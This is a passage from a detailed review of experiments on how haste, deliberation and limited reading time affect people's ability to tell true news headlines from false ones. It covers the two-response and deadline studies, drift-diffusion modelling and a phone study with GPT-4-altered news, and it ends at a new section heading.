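The main study, with 1,012 participants and political headlines, gave a *b* of 0.36 (0.20 to 0.52). The ratio is *e*<sup>0.36</sup>, or about 1.43, with an interval from 1.22 to 1.68. Nearly all of the change was in the false headlines. The coefficient for the second answer, *r*, was −0.38, so the odds of accepting a false headline fell by about a third. Someone who had accepted 30 per cent of the false headlines in haste would accept about 23 per cent on reconsidering. For true headlines, the change was close to zero (−0.38 + 0.36 = −0.02).

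People were already fairly good at the task when hurried, keeping most of their ability to discriminate. Dividing logistic coefficients by about 1.7 converts them roughly to the scale of *d'*. On that scale, people's discrimination for concordant headlines was about 0.9 when they answered in haste, and reconsidering added about 0.2.

Participants also called politically concordant headlines accurate more often than discordant ones, and this gap was larger for true headlines than for false ones. The gap did not grow when people had time to think, contrary to the motivated reasoning account. The interaction between answer (first or second) and concordance was 0.004, with an interval from −0.16 to 0.17. The improvement in discrimination also did not differ reliably between concordant and discordant headlines (0.03, interval −0.14 to 0.21).

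This is good evidence against a large polarising effect of deliberation, but a moderate effect could have gone undetected. The partisan gap for false headlines was only 0.21 on the model's scale in the hasty answers. If the true effect were at the lower end of the interval, −0.16, deliberation would have widened that gap by about three quarters.

The experiment also helps explain the earlier correlations. People with higher CRT scores were better at telling true headlines from false ones even in their hasty answers, which suggests that they have better intuitions or know more. The link was stronger in the second answers, so they also gained more from deliberating.

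### Haste and unwelcome true stories

The paper's subtitle, *Deliberation reduces belief in false (but not true) news headlines*, describes the difference between the same people's first and second answers. But compared with the group that answered only once, people answering in haste believed false headlines more, whether politically concordant or discordant, and also believed true discordant headlines less. Haste had no effect on belief in true concordant headlines.

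The table gives the advantage in discrimination as a ratio of odds ratios, where 1 means no difference. The figures for political headlines are calculated from the published coefficients, assuming that concordant headlines were the model's baseline. This assumption fits the paper's description of the results.

| Comparison | Concordant | Discordant | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second answer over hasty first answer | 1.43 | 1.48 | 1.60 |
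| Single unhurried answer over hasty first answer | 1.40 | 1.73 | 1.84 |
| Single unhurried answer over second answer | 1.03 | 1.25 | 1.26 |

When people who had answered in haste judged the headlines again, they became as accurate as those who had not been rushed on concordant headlines, but only partly closed the gap on discordant and neutral ones. Bago and colleagues interpret this as anchoring, meaning that the hasty answer limited how much the later one improved. For example, someone who has just dismissed a true story that reflects badly on her party may stick to that judgement when she sees the story again. The researchers don't explain why this didn't happen with concordant headlines.

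If anchoring did occur, the within-person comparison of first and second answers underestimates how much haste reduces accuracy, at least for discordant and neutral news. Anchoring would also explain how the comparison could miss the effect on true headlines, because people who wrongly rejected unwelcome true stories at first mostly kept rejecting them.

The results for true headlines fit poorly with the motivated reasoning account. Hurried people believed unwelcome true news less than unhurried people did, but believed welcome true news no less, so haste widened the partisan gap for true stories. Pfänder and Altay's meta-analysis found that excessive scepticism towards unwelcome news is a common error, and time to think seems to have reduced it here.

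But the evidence for this difference between concordant and discordant headlines is weak. The *p*-values for the two group comparisons were 0.035 and 0.037, and the researchers had not planned the comparison of hasty answers with single answers before seeing the data. The evidence for the general finding that haste impairs discrimination is much stronger, with a *p*-value below 0.0001 in both the within-person and the between-group comparison.

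### Objections to the experiment

Asking participants the same question twice may suggest that they should change their answer. They may also guess that the researchers expect the slower answer to be better, since people generally regard deliberation as superior to intuition (*Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition*, 2025). But participants could not have produced this result just by changing their answers to seem thoughtful, because switching to "no" indiscriminately would also have lowered their belief in true headlines. The comparison with the single-answer group is another safeguard, since that group had no earlier answer to revise and still distinguished true headlines from false ones better than the hurried group did.

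Belief in the false headlines fell the second time, and the repetition effect probably made that fall smaller, since it would have raised belief.

An effect of reading is harder to rule out, because slower readers may have used their second look to finish the headline. Comparing the hurried group with the single-answer group doesn't solve this, because the single-answer group also had unlimited time to read. The experiment therefore shows that the restrictions impaired judgement, but not how much of the harm came from lost deliberation and how much from poor reading. Participants may also have deliberated somewhat before giving their hasty answers, since psychologists haven't established a deadline or memory load that rules this out, and that would make the measured effect too small.

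Bago and colleagues departed from their preregistered plan in one respect. They had intended to drop every trial on which someone failed to remember the dots, since that person may have been ignoring the memory task. But people with higher CRT scores remembered the dots slightly better, with a correlation of 0.11. The researchers kept the failed trials because dropping them would have removed more answers from less reflective people and left an unrepresentative set of hasty judgements. Their reason is sound, although changing an analysis after seeing the data is usually suspect. They also ran the planned analysis and found no notable differences. They excluded the 4.1 per cent of trials on which people missed the deadline, because these had no first answer.

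All the participants came from Mechanical Turk and were not representative of Americans. The researchers replied that they did not need a balanced sample, because they were comparing concordant with discordant headlines across both parties, not Republicans with Democrats. That reasoning holds if deliberation affects both parties in the same way. If it made Republicans more partisan and Democrats less so, the average could show no change. The pattern that Ross and colleagues later found among Republicans makes this a real possibility, and Bago and colleagues recommended a more representative study to look for such differences.

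Kahan raised another doubt about this kind of research in a 2018 blog post. On average, participants in these studies don't believe the false headlines, so the people whom misinformation most affects may be missing. Bago and colleagues accepted that this was a problem and suggested using social media advertisements to recruit people who had shared false stories. But Kahan went too far in his title, where he wrote that apparently no one falls for fake news. *A light reanalysis* of Pennycook and Rand's data, on the psychologist Tom Stafford's website, shows that most participants rated at least some of the false stories as accurate. Experiments on such people can show how haste affects ordinary readers, but committed believers in a false story may reason about it differently.

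### Whether an accuracy question can reveal partisan reasoning

Kahan also suggested to Pennycook and Rand that asking people to judge accuracy might make them more analytical and objective than they usually are. In his earlier research, political and religious differences shrank greatly when he asked people about facts rather than their personal beliefs. Pennycook and Rand conceded that asking about belief might weaken or even reverse the correlation they had found, and that reminding people of their political identity might encourage motivated reasoning. The same concern applies to Bago and colleagues, who asked explicitly about accuracy. Their participants still favoured headlines that matched their politics, so the question had not removed partisanship altogether. But they had no audience to impress or opponent to argue with, and people may use deliberation differently when they do.

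The task also matters. In the handgun problem, a numerate person who dislikes the tempting answer can work through the table and find a better one. A headline gives the reader nothing to calculate, so they can only judge whether the story is plausible. The false stories in these experiments were often implausible even to people who would have liked them to be true. Pennycook and Rand suggest that analytic thinking usually protects people from false beliefs, except where they lack the knowledge to use it well, as with climate science. If so, both sets of findings could be correct for the material they tested.

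The experiment also tests only one version of motivated reasoning, in which deliberation increases partisan bias. Political loyalty might instead shape the first impression. The partisan gap would then appear in the hasty answers and might not change after deliberation, which is what Bago and colleagues observed. They acknowledged that other versions of the theory may make different predictions.

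Partisan bias can be large even where deliberation doesn't increase it. Perez Santangelo and Solovey (2023), in *Understanding belief in political statements*, asked people to judge statements by politicians. Participants were much more inclined to believe statements that suited their politics (an effect of about 0.66), but only slightly better at judging whether those statements were true (about 0.08). Dolan (2024), in *Troubling study shows “politics can trump truth” to a surprising degree*, describes research at Stanford University in which people favoured news that suited their politics, whether or not it was true, regardless of their education or analytical ability.

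It is still unclear how much of this bias comes from loyalty and how much from differences in what Democrats and Republicans know or believe. Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski examined the question in 2026 and concluded that having the facts is not the whole explanation, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?*.

### Later evidence

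As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published a direct replication of the two-response experiment with political headlines. The evidence for the anchoring effect, and for its absence with concordant headlines, therefore still comes from the original data.

The broader claim that haste impairs discrimination has more support. Sultan and colleagues found this effect with a six-second deadline and no memory load, and *AI-supported real-time news evaluation reveals effects of time constraint on misinformation discernment* (2026) reports it when researchers limited reading time. Bago and his co-authors have applied the two-response method to conspiracy theories and climate arguments, and the results were less favourable to the classical account.

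Gawronski, Ng and Luke, in *Truth Sensitivity and Partisan Bias in Responses to Misinformation* (2023), came closest to retesting the two accounts against each other. They ran four preregistered experiments with 2,423 participants and removed the names of news sources, so that people could not recognise a false story by its dubious publisher. In one experiment they varied how much people reflected while taking in the statements, and more reflection made people better at telling true statements from false ones. Partisan bias was strong throughout and increased with people's confidence in their judgements, but it was unrelated to how well they told true from false overall.

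Bago and colleagues concluded that encouraging people to think more would do more good than harm, but their experiment supports a narrower claim. They compared hurried, distracted judgements with those of people free to think as much or as little as they liked. Removing the time pressure and distraction improved accuracy, but urging an unhurried reader to think more might have a smaller effect or none.

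## Headlines judged under a six-second deadline

Bago and colleagues hurried people and occupied their memory at the same time, so their experiment does not isolate the effect of time pressure. Sultan and colleagues used only a deadline. They recruited American Democrats and Republicans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and analysed the answers of 760 of them. Of these, 382 could take as long as they liked to judge whether each of 32 headlines was accurate, while the other 378 had six seconds per headline, with a timer counting down on the screen. Anyone who answered late lost the five pence that a correct answer would have earned.

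The researchers chose six seconds after a pilot study in which 55 people judged the headlines without a time limit and took a median of 6.9 seconds. The deadline was therefore fairly mild, and participants missed it on only 2 per cent of headlines. After each judgement, they had unlimited time to say whether they had seen or heard of the headline before.

### What the deadline cost

The unhurried group judged 72.7 per cent of the headlines correctly and the hurried group 69.6 per cent, a difference of about one headline in a set of 32. Discrimination (*d'*) was also lower in the hurried group, at 1.17 compared with 1.44. Sultan and colleagues estimated this difference at 0.26, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.18 to 0.34. If their Bayesian model is right, there is a 95 per cent probability that the true value lies in that range. They call an effect credible when the interval excludes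 zero, as it does here.

The overlap between the intervals for the two groups' scores (1.23 to 1.64 and 0.97 to 1.38) gives little reason to doubt the difference. Much of the uncertainty in each score is about how hard these particular headlines were to judge, and it largely cancels out in the comparison because both groups judged the same headlines.

Response bias hardly differed between the groups. Both leaned towards answering "false", with a *c* of 0.39 without the deadline and 0.34 with it. The difference of 0.05 was not statistically credible (−0.02 to 0.13, where positive values mean a shift towards "true"). These figures, like those for *d'*, cover only headlines that participants did not recognise.

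The tendency to answer "false" slightly reduced accuracy. Half the headlines were true and every correct answer earned the same amount, so the best threshold was the midpoint, where *c* is 0. The unhurried group set a stricter threshold and lost roughly one and a half percentage points of accuracy. Sultan and colleagues suggest that participants may have expected more false headlines than there were, or may have minded believing a falsehood more than doubting a truth. The tendency may also depend on which headlines researchers pick. *Susceptibility to online misinformation* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2024) pooled 256,337 judgements from 31 American experiments and found no overall tendency towards either answer, although participants favoured "true" in some experiments and "false" in others.

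Participants under the deadline may also have relied on the name of the outlet, which appeared with each headline in a Facebook post and takes very little time to read. In the 2024 meta-analysis by Sultan and colleagues, discrimination was higher by 0.44 in experiments that displayed the source. If participants relied on the source, a deadline might impair their judgements more when the outlet is unfamiliar or missing. The 2022 experiment cannot show whether this is true, because every headline came with its source.

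### Reflection, politics and familiarity

The researchers also measured reflection, using four questions that required less arithmetic than the bat-and-ball problem. One was "If you overtake the runner in second place, what place are you in?" The tempting answer is first, but the correct answer is second. In the unhurried group, people one standard deviation above the average score had a *d'* about 0.30 higher than people one standard deviation below it. The deadline changed this difference by only −0.04 (interval from −0.19 to 0.11).

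This result is slightly at odds with the classical account. If reflective people do better because they use their time to correct first impressions, a deadline should shrink their advantage. Bago and colleagues did find a stronger link between CRT scores and discrimination in the second, unhurried answers. But the two results don't contradict each other, because the interval here is wide enough that the deadline could have removed more than half of the advantage.

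Participants set a lower threshold for headlines that agreed with their politics than for those that did not. The gap was 0.21 in the unhurried group, and the deadline changed it by 0.00 (−0.08 to 0.08). On the motivated reasoning account, the gap should have been smaller under the deadline, but the data rule out a reduction of much more than a third. In the two-response experiment, the partisan gap was also about the same in hasty and considered answers.

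One result seems to favour the motivated reasoning account. In the unhurried group, the partisan gap in thresholds was wider among people with higher CRT scores (interaction estimate 0.11, interval 0.01 to 0.22). Under the deadline, the interaction was close to zero and not credible. One possible interpretation is that reflective people need time to be partisan, and the deadline took that time away.

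But an effect that is credible in one group and not in the other may be the same size in both. A post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, *The difference between “statistically significant” and “not statistically significant”* (2005), describes researchers who mistake this pattern for a difference between groups and then explain a difference they haven't shown to exist. A later post, *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), gives the example of two identical experiments with *p*-values of 0.005 and 0.2. The first looks like strong evidence and the second like none, yet the estimates are only 1.53 standard errors apart. The standard error of the difference between them is √2 times that of either estimate, so the difference is about 1.1 of its own standard errors, which chance could easily produce.

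Sultan and colleagues compare the groups directly, which is the right test. The interaction was 0.10 lower under the deadline, with an interval from −0.24 to 0.05, so the deadline may have abolished the effect or done nothing to it. The deadline's effect is also uncertain for a second interaction, in which CRT scores helped discrimination less for concordant headlines than for discordant ones. This interaction was −0.23 in the unhurried group and about zero in the hurried group, but the interval for the difference runs from −0.07 to 0.50.

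Researchers still disagree about whether reflective people are more partisan. Batailler and colleagues found no such pattern in their reanalysis. The 2024 meta-analysis found one, with an effect of 0.16 on the threshold (0.09 to 0.24). Sultan and colleagues advise treating the effect with caution because it is small, and note that studies with large, representative samples have failed to reproduce it.

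Familiarity had by far the largest effect on the threshold, shifting it by 1.50 towards "true" in the unhurried group. The model's estimates imply that a typical reader believes a typical false headline about 13 per cent of the time if she doesn't recognise it and about 72 per cent of the time if she does. Readers were also worse at telling true headlines from false ones when the headlines were familiar, with a *d'* lower by 0.40.

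Familiarity had a slightly weaker effect on the threshold under the deadline, by 0.17 (0.05 to 0.29). Dual-process theorists would expect it to matter more in haste, since recognition comes quickly and without effort. Sultan and colleagues suggest that hurrying may have made the headlines feel less easy to process, and familiar claims seem true partly because they feel easy to process. They also consider whether people had too little time to recognise the headlines, but cite Pachur and Hertwig's finding that people recognise names such as those of cities very fast and rely on recognition more under time pressure. The comparison is loose, because a headline with a picture is more complicated than a city's name.

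The familiarity result is also hard to interpret because participants reported whether they knew a headline after judging it, and someone who has just called a story true may be readier to say she has heard it before. The study did not assign people to see some headlines in advance, as experiments on the repetition effect do. The size of the familiarity effect, and its small drop under time pressure, could therefore partly reflect how people answered the familiarity question.

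### Comparison with the two-response experiment

In the two-response experiment, people believed fewer false headlines when they reconsidered, while their belief in true headlines stayed the same. In the deadline experiment, hurried people were less accurate about both kinds. The table gives both results as *d'* and *c*. The first two rows follow from Sultan and colleagues' estimates for a typical participant and unfamiliar headlines. The last two apply Bago and colleagues' coefficients to someone who believes 30 per cent of false headlines when hurried.

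| Condition | True headlines believed | False headlines believed | *d'* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline experiment, no limit | 63% | 13% | 1.44 | 0.39 |
| Deadline experiment, six seconds | 60% | 18% | 1.17 | 0.34 |
| Two-response, reconsidered | 67% | 23% | 1.18 | 0.15 |
| Two-response, in haste | 67% | 30% | 0.96 | 0.04 |

If haste raises *z*(*F*), the measure for false headlines, by *x* and leaves *z*(*H*), the measure for true ones, unchanged, then *d'* falls by *x* and *c* falls by *x*/2. In the two-response experiment, *x* was about 0.2, so haste made people worse at telling true from false and somewhat more willing to answer "true". These two effects cancelled out for true headlines, so belief in them did not change. Sultan and colleagues found a fall in discrimination of about the same size, but no credible change in willingness to answer "true".

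The two experiments disagree less than they appear to. Sultan and colleagues' estimate of bias also moved towards "true", by 0.05, with an interval extending to 0.13. That interval includes the shift of 0.1 found in the two-response experiment, so their finding of "no credible change" doesn't rule out the same pattern.

The results also differ partly because Bago and colleagues compared the same people's two answers, while Sultan and colleagues compared two groups. When Bago and colleagues compared groups, haste also reduced belief in true headlines that were discordant, which resembles Sultan and colleagues' result, but not in those that were concordant. Sultan and colleagues' estimates suggest a smaller loss of discrimination for concordant headlines than for discordant ones, but the difference of 0.08 was not credible (−0.07 to 0.23).

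If a real difference in bias remains, the memory load is an obvious possible explanation, because Street and Kingstone found that a distracting task increased "true" answers when people had to choose between "true" and "false". Seeing every headline twice could also explain it. Being asked again may prompt people to look for something wrong with a headline, which would raise *c* on the second answer, although the repetition effect would lower it.

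Payment may also have mattered. Sultan and colleagues paid equally for correct answers to true and false headlines, which gave participants a reason not to favour either answer when hurried. Bago and colleagues describe no such bonus. The headlines also differed, and because response bias varies so much between experiments, the effect of haste on it may vary too. Testing these explanations would require changing one feature at a time, for example by adding the dots to the six-second deadline for half of the participants.

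### Why less time means more errors

In many tasks, including many unrelated to news or reasoning, people make more mistakes when they answer faster. Psychologists call this the speed–accuracy trade-off. A standard explanation is the drift-diffusion model, which *The Diffusion Decision Model* (Ratcliff and McKoon, 2008) illustrates with a task in which people see a cloud of dots, some moving at random and the rest moving together, and have to say whether the second group is going left or right.

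In the model, the viewer collects evidence over time. The running total starts between two boundaries, one for each answer, and the viewer answers as soon as it reaches either. The total drifts towards the correct boundary on average, but noise pushes it back and forth and can carry it to the wrong one, causing an error. The two most important quantities are *v*, the average rate at which evidence builds up, and *a*, the distance between the boundaries. Someone who wants to be quick sets the boundaries closer together, so the total reaches one sooner, but noise is more likely to carry it to the wrong one. Ratcliff and McKoon could account for the effect of telling people to be fast or accurate by changing only *a*.

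If the noise has a variance of 1 per unit of time and the total starts at a distance *s* from the wrong boundary, the probability of a correct answer is

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1 - e^{-2vs}}{1 - e^{-2va}}$$

An unbiased viewer starts halfway, so *s* = *a*/2 and the numerator becomes 1 − *e*<sup>−*va*</sup>. The denominator is the product of 1 − *e*<sup>−*va*</sup> and 1 + *e*<sup>−*va*</sup>, which leaves

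$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-va}}$$

With *v* = 0.5 and *a* = 2, the viewer is right about 73 per cent of the time. Lowering *a* to 1.6 reduces her accuracy only slightly, to about 69 per cent, but cuts her average decision time by about a third, from 0.92 to 0.61 units. The two accuracy figures resemble those in the deadline experiment, but the values of *v* and *a* were chosen for convenience as an illustration and were not fitted to the data.

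The model has a single process, which makes more mistakes if it stops earlier. It doesn't include a separate, deliberate process that corrects intuitions. The classical account predicts that accuracy will fall under a deadline, but we'd expect the same if people judged headlines through a single process and had less time for it.

The model can also account for the small change in bias. Suppose readers lean towards "false" because they demand more of a headline before counting it as evidence for "true". Ratcliff and McKoon note that this works exactly like moving the threshold in signal detection theory. In the unbiased-start version, closer boundaries then shrink *d'* and *c* in roughly the same proportion. Reducing *a* by a fifth, as in the example, would lower *d'* from 1.44 to about 1.15 and *c* from 0.39 to about 0.31. Sultan and colleagues' estimates under the deadline were 1.17 and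 0.34. Two numbers cannot confirm a model, and other explanations would fit them too, but the match shows that the results can be explained with few assumptions about intuition and deliberation.

Researchers can't tell from accuracy alone whether people moved their boundaries, because accuracy depends only on the product of *a* and *v*. Keeping *a* at 2 and lowering *v* to 0.4 gives the same 69 per cent, and might describe a hurried reader who skims the headline and takes in poorer evidence. Researchers can separate the two explanations by looking at the full spread of response times. Weaker evidence slows the slowest answers about four times as much as the fastest ones, whereas the ratio is nearer two to one when the boundaries move. Sultan and colleagues recommend fitting such models to judgements of news, but did not do so themselves.

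The model may not suit judgements about headlines, though. Ratcliff and McKoon restrict it to decisions that involve a single stage and take less than about 1.5 seconds on average. Reading a headline, recalling what one knows and weighing the source takes longer and probably involves several stages. Some researchers apply the model to slower tasks anyway. In *Quantifying the impact of persuasiveness, cautiousness and prior beliefs in (mis)information sharing*, Alvarez-Zuzek, La Cava and colleagues (2024) fitted it to decisions about sharing headlines, some of which took more than a minute. They report a good fit, but they treated everyone in an age group as identical, and being willing to share a story is not the same as believing it.

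### What observed response times can't show

Deliberation would be much easier to study if we could record how long people take without a deadline and treat slow answers as the deliberate ones. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Interrupting the Chain*, did something like this in a study of AI-generated disinformation. They showed 504 people short news texts, some written by humans and others by language models such as GPT-4o, and asked whether each text was real or fake news and whether a human or a machine had written it. The median response took 34 seconds. Answers slower than the median were right about real and fake news 74.1 per cent of the time, compared with 67.3 per cent for the faster ones.

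That gap is more than twice as large as the one in the deadline experiment, but it doesn't show that taking longer helped anyone, because careful people may both take longer and know more. Suppose careful readers are right 77 per cent of the time and careless readers 64 per cent, however long they take. If careful readers give three-quarters of the slow answers and a quarter of the fast ones, slow answers will be right about 74 per cent of the time and fast ones about 67 per cent. These are almost exactly the observed figures, even though slowing down would help nobody in the example.

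Differences in difficulty between items can also produce a misleading pattern. Most people reject an absurd story quickly and correctly, while a plausible falsehood takes longer to judge and fools more of them, so fast answers would look more accurate than slow ones. In the simplest drift-diffusion model, with an unbiased start, correct and wrong answers take equally long on average. Errors become slower than correct answers when the strength of the evidence varies between items, and faster when the starting point varies. The relationship between time and accuracy can therefore be positive, negative or absent, even if the person always thinks in the same way.

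Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*, demonstrated this problem with a game about generosity. Earlier researchers had found that people who decided quickly gave more, and taken this as a sign that generosity is intuitive. Krajbich and colleagues gave each of 175 students 40 points and let them put any number into a pool shared by a group of four. When each point in the pool returned 0.9 points to every member, the faster half of the students contributed more than the slower half (70 per cent of their points against 58). When it returned only 0.3 points, the faster half contributed less (14 per cent against 38). People decided quickly when the choice was easy for them, and which choice was easy depended on the payoffs.

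They point out that their criticism doesn't directly address experiments that impose time pressure, because in those the researcher decides who has to hurry. Some versions of dual-process theory also don't use speed to separate the two kinds of thinking. A commentary on their paper, also titled *Rethinking fast and slow* (Pennycook, Fugelsang and colleagues, 2016), distinguishes thinking that a stimulus sets off automatically from thinking that depends on working memory. A slow answer could come from an intuition that took a long time to arrive, or from a reader who was interrupted.

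Loth and colleagues present their comparison as descriptive and did not test it with a method that accounts for each person giving several answers. Participants spotted 71.2 per cent of fake items among their first ten texts but only 60.9 per cent among texts 21 to 30. If they also answered faster later in the session, many of the fast answers would have come when they were doing worse, and tiredness or boredom could explain part of the gap.

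## News read for seven seconds on a phone

Sultan and colleagues gave people six seconds to both read a headline and answer. Yury Shevchenko, Tom Buchanan and Ulf-Dietrich Reips limited only the reading time. For *AI-supported real-time news evaluation reveals effects of time constraint on misinformation discernment*, they had students judge fresh news on their own phones for two weeks. On about half of the occasions, the text disappeared after seven seconds, but the students could then take as long as they liked to answer.

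### One story in three versions

The participants were 110 students at the University of Konstanz in Germany in the spring of 2024. Three times a day, a server picked up a story within about a minute of publication and notified the students. The stories came from the German news service Tagesschau for 93 students and from BBC News for the other 17. A typical item had a headline and up to three sentences of text.

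The server also asked GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, for two new versions of each story at the same length, one as close as possible to the original and one containing misinformation. Each student then saw one of the three versions at random. *Samply Stream API* (Shevchenko and Reips, 2025) gives an example about Ukraine's top general. In the original, he was considering a leadership shake-up and insisted that the situation on the eastern front "remains difficult, but controlled". In the false version, he suspected foreign interference in the leadership and claimed that the situation was deteriorating "amid uncontrolled chaos".

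Because the same story appeared in true and false forms, differences in topic could not explain why people believed one more than the other. Machine-written wording was not enough to put readers off, since students gave the originals an average rating of 3.62 out of 5 and the machine-written paraphrases 3.60. The researchers therefore counted both as true news, which made about two-thirds of the items true.

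Before seeing an item, students reported where they were, who was with them and how noisy and distracting their surroundings were. After seeing it, they rated how likely the news was to be correct, from 1 ("extremely unlikely") to 5 ("extremely likely"), and said whether they would share it, whether they had heard it before and whether they wanted to read more. Finally, they learned which version they had seen and could click a link to the original story.

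### What the limit changed

The students completed 39 of these surveys on average, which left 4,189 judgements after exclusions. True news received an average rating of 3.61 and false news 2.63. The researchers' statistical model, which allows for differences between students and between stories, gives these estimates:

| | No limit | Seven seconds |
|---|---|---|
| True news | 3.65 | 3.59 |
| False news | 2.56 | 2.77 |
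| Gap | 1.09 | 0.82 |

The limit reduced the gap by 0.27, or about a quarter. The standard error is 0.07, so the reduction could plausibly be from 0.13 to 0.41. It is about 0.24 standard deviations of the ratings, which is close to the loss of *d'* under the six-second deadline. The two are only roughly comparable, because a difference between average ratings also depends on how people use the scale.

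Most of the change was in the ratings of false items, which rose. The ratings of true items fell slightly, by an amount that could easily be due to chance. With the time limit, students called fewer false items "extremely unlikely" and gave more of the other answers, including "extremely likely", so they weren't simply moving towards the middle of the scale.

The limit had no detectable effect on whether students wanted to share the news, but this is weak evidence that it had none. Students were willing to share only 11 per cent of true items and 7 per cent of false ones, so the analysis of false news relies on roughly 100 positive answers. Given the margin of error, the limit could have halved or almost doubled the odds of sharing false news relative to true news. Students were also asked about sharing straight after they were asked about accuracy, which may have made them more cautious.

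After learning whether an item was true, students clicked through to the original story less often if the item was false, but the seven-second limit narrowed this difference (*p* = 0.024). The researchers suggest that students who had only seven seconds with a false item wanted to read it properly and find out what was wrong with it. That is a plausible guess, although the screen had already shown them the false version beside the original. The result also comes from only about 100 clicks on false items.

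### Time to read and time to think

Shevchenko and his co-authors think that students may have deliberated less under the seven-second limit. But the limit did not stop them from deliberating, since they could think for as long as they wanted after the text disappeared. In the unlimited condition, the text stayed on the screen beside the questions, so students could finish reading, reread a sentence and check a detail while choosing their answer. Students with seven seconds had to rely on what they had managed to read and remember.

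Some of the students probably didn't finish reading. Shevchenko and Reips took the seven-second limit from Bago and colleagues, who had set it to suit different headlines. Adults read ordinary English non-fiction at roughly 18 letters a second, or about 128 letters in seven seconds. The original item about the Ukrainian general has 130 letters and the false version has 153. A reader at that speed would have got as far as "deteriorating" in the false version and missed the mention of uncontrolled chaos. This is only a rough guide, because many students read faster and most in the study were reading German. But when the researchers asked about technical problems at the end of the study, 7 of the 55 students who replied complained that the text had disappeared before they could read it.

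Incomplete reading could also explain why the limit mainly affected false news. The false items were real stories with some of the content changed. A reader who misses the changed part is left with something that looks like ordinary news, and so is a reader who misses part of a true item. Suppose that students missed the crucial words on a proportion *q* of the timed trials, and then gave an average rating of *u* whichever version they had seen. The averages under the limit would be

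$$\text{true: } 3.65(1 - q) + uq \qquad \text{false: } 2.56(1 - q) + uq$$

These match the estimates in the table if *q* is about 0.25 and *u* about 3.4, so the whole effect would follow if students missed the false detail a quarter of the time and then rated the item almost as highly as true news. Two unknowns can nearly always fit two numbers, so the match isn't evidence that this happened. But it does show that the results can be explained without any change in how much the students deliberated.

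Even students who reached the end had little chance to reread. Elizabeth Schotter and her colleagues studied rereading with 40 college students, as Mikulak describes in *Don't Believe What You Read Only Once*. In some sentences, each word turned into a row of Xs as soon as the reader's eyes moved on. The students understood these sentences less well than normal ones, even when the sentences were straightforward. *Processing Information During Regressions* cautions that the Xs may also have harmed comprehension in ways other than preventing rereading.

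Even without time pressure, how much people read affects how well they judge news. In *Testing the effect of information on discerning the veracity of news*, people who could see a whole article were better at judging whether it was true than people who saw only the headline and opening.

This doesn't rule out an effect of deliberation. Students may have answered quickly once the text had disappeared because there was nothing left to examine. Rereading can also be part of deliberation, as when someone doubts a claim and goes back to check its wording. But if the problem is incomplete reading, the practical advice would be to finish the item, because reflecting on only half of it may not help much.

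### An experiment that would separate them

A better test would vary the reading, the presence of the text and the time to answer separately. Researchers could first measure how fast each student reads, then assign every item at random to one of four conditions:

| Condition | Time to read | Text visible while answering | Time to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full access | Enough to finish | Yes | Unlimited |
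| Text removed | Enough to finish | No | Unlimited |
| Short reading | Too little to finish | No | Unlimited |
| Quick answer | Enough to finish | No | Three seconds |

The Konstanz study compared something like "full access" with something like "short reading", so it changed two things at once. If students do worse with "text removed" than with "full access", the loss comes from having to rely on memory instead of checking the text. A further loss with "short reading" would come from taking in less of the item. If students do worse with "quick answer" than with "text removed", time to think itself matters, because students in both conditions have read the same amount.

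Students might start judging an item before they finish reading it, which would give those in the "quick answer" condition extra time to think. To limit this, the researchers could put the false detail in the last few words. They could also ask students to recall that detail after rating the item's accuracy. If students in the "short reading" condition often get the detail wrong, and their ratings are less accurate mainly on those items, incomplete reading is the more likely explanation.

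Such an experiment would need about 8,800 judgements per comparison to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect half the size of the one in Konstanz. With four conditions of equal size, it would need about 17,700 in total, or roughly 450 students completing 39 surveys each.

### Evidence from daily life

The Konstanz students judged news that had just come out, wherever they happened to be, whereas in most experiments on haste people judge a batch of old headlines in one sitting. The students reported no previous knowledge of 74 per cent of the true items and 84 per cent of the false ones. Each student judged items both with and without the seven-second limit, so differences between careful and careless people cannot explain the result.

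The setting also let the researchers study ordinary distractions. Before they had results, Shevchenko and Reips suggested in *Evaluation of news headlines in real-time* that a distracting situation might increase belief in misinformation. The published paper reports no such effect. This is weak evidence against the effect, because the students only reported whether they had zero, one or several distractions, and were not assigned to noisy or quiet places. Experimenters have much more control over distraction when they make people remember a pattern of dots.

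Fazio, Pillai and Patel also used phones to study the repetition effect outside the laboratory. *The effects of repetition on belief in naturalistic settings* analyses ratings from 435 Americans who were sent trivia statements by text message over 15 days. People believed a statement more if they had seen it more often, up to 16 times, and the increase was about the same for true and false statements. Repetition therefore made people more inclined to answer "true" without making them noticeably worse at telling true from false. The seven-second limit, by contrast, reduced the difference between ratings of true and false news.

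The Konstanz study still differed from scrolling through a feed, because students saw one item at a time and knew that questions would follow. *Yourfeed* (2022), which introduces software that imitates a social media feed, points out that showing posts one at a time forces people to attend to each. In a pilot study with 876 participants, people spent the most time on the top post and the least on the bottom one. In daily life, then, people spend less time on some posts than on others, and they may skim the ones they care least about. A randomly imposed time limit shows what happens when people can't choose how long to spend on each post.

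The sample was also narrow. The 110 participants were psychology students with an average age of 22, and 96 were women. They are probably practised readers, so the same time limit might impair judgement more among older or less educated people, though perhaps less among people who know more about the news.

Students learned the truth after every item, often with the false version next to the original, so over two weeks they could have learned to recognise the changes GPT-4 tends to make. The researchers acknowledge that this may have improved the students' judgement and think their results may understate the real effect. The results could also overstate it, because someone who has learned to look for one suspicious detail depends more on reading the whole item, so the limit might have hurt trained students more than it would hurt ordinary readers. Comparing the first few days with the last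 few would help show which happened.

The most serious limitation may be the falsehoods used. An item counted as false because the researchers had told GPT-4 to add misinformation, and some of its inventions may have been close to the truth. The general's front line, for example, could well have been deteriorating. People who spread false stories usually choose them to attract attention or serve a cause, while GPT-4 altered whatever Tagesschau or the BBC had just published. Researchers can use real falsehoods and still keep the news fresh. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* had people judge real articles, including 13 false or misleading ones, on ten separate days, and everyone who judged a given article did so within the same 24 hours. Adding a seven-second limit to that procedure would show whether brief reading also makes people more likely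 to believe false stories already in circulation.

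## Repeated trivia claims judged in under a second

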